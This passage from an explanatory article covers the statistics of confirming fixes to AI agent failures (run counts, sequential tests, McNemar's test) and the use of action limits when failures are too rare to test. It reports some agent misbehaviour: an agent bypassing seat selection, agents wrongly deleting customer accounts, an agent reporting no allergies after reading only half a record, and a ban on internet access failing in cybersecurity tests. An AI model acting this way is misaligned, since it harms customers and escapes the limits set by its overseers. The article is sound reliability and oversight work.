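This applies to a fix that removes the failure completely. Smaller changes take more runs to detect. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) calculates that detecting a drop of 10 percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. With 50 scenarios and complex runs that cost $5 to $15 each, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000. The figure of 100 fits an agent whose success rate is already known to be 90%. If the team also has to measure the old version, it needs about 215 runs of each version.

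Bhardwaj therefore lets a test end in one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. The software updates the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough, which cut the number of runs by 78% in the experiments. For AQuA's seat-selection failures, a clean run is 1.76 times as likely if the failure rate has fallen to 2 in 32 than if it is still 15 in 32. After six clean runs in a row, the ratio is about 30, past the limit of 18 that corresponds to the same two error risks. For a fix that lowers a failure rate from 0.01% to 0.001%, each clean run multiplies the ratio by only 1.00009, so reaching 18 takes about 32,000 clean runs.

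Another of Bhardwaj's methods compares summaries of the agent's behavior, such as which tools it used. It detected 86% of changes where pass-or-fail results detected none. But a change in behavior is not necessarily for the worse, so someone still has to look at what changed.

Running both versions on the same tasks saves runs, because only the tasks with different outcomes matter. If the new version alone succeeds on b tasks and the old version alone on c, McNemar's test calculates

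(b − c)² / (b + c)

and treats a value above 3.84 as unlikely to be chance. If the new version fixes 15 tasks and breaks 2, the value is 9.9. If it fixes 30 and breaks 17, the gain is the same but the value is only 3.6. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that the test treats each outcome as fixed and so does not show how much a repeated run would differ. Its researchers therefore ran both versions of every agent two more times with one of their models. Repeating the old version also reveals how many of the failures would have disappeared without a fix.

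### Limits for failures too rare to test

The evidence that diagnosis leads to prevention comes from frequent failures. AQuA's agent bypassed seat selection in nearly half of the replayed sessions, and GPT-4.1 failed 40% of the airline tasks that Song and colleagues studied. The tools also rely on having multiple failures to analyze. Google's *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* recommends the company's automatic grouping of failures for ten or more cases, but a critical failure may never occur that many times.

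For a wrong deletion that happens once in 10,000 runs, the 30,000 clean runs would cost $150,000 to $450,000 at Bhardwaj's prices. An agent with a million live runs a year would complete them in 11 days, but more customers could lose their accounts during the test.

Replaying the situation that produced a failure can sometimes get around this, because a failure that is rare overall may be common in that situation. If the agent deletes the wrong account in 20% of attempts when two customers have the same name, 14 replays without a wrong deletion are good evidence that the fix works in that situation, but they provide no evidence about wrong deletions that have other causes.

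A limit on what the agent can do covers those too, because it does not depend on how the failure begins. The operator could let the agent delete only the account of the customer it is talking to, or replace deletion with a deactivation that becomes final after 30 days. In the million-run example, the 30-day delay would make all 100 wrong deletions reversible, including the 10 the monitor misses, provided somebody notices in time, as the locked-out customer probably would. Engineers can test the delay by deleting a dummy account with the agent's own login and checking that the data survive.

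How much a limit hinders an agent depends on how often the agent needs the restricted action. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, an Amazon coding tool. Of its tool calls, 96.9% only read data, so a rule requiring approval for the rest would affect about one call in 32. In one incident, the agent delivered a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and an engineer decided what to do. An airline agent that mostly changes bookings would need approval far more often under the same rule, so its operator would have to restrict particular kinds of change instead.

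Limits can also fail, as the ban on internet access did in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Engineers therefore need to retest each limit after every change to the system around the agent. Some critical failures also need no special permission. For example, an agent can read half of a medical record and report that the patient has no allergies, using only its permission to read data and write replies. Preventing that harm still depends on better tools, detection, or a person who checks the record before acting.
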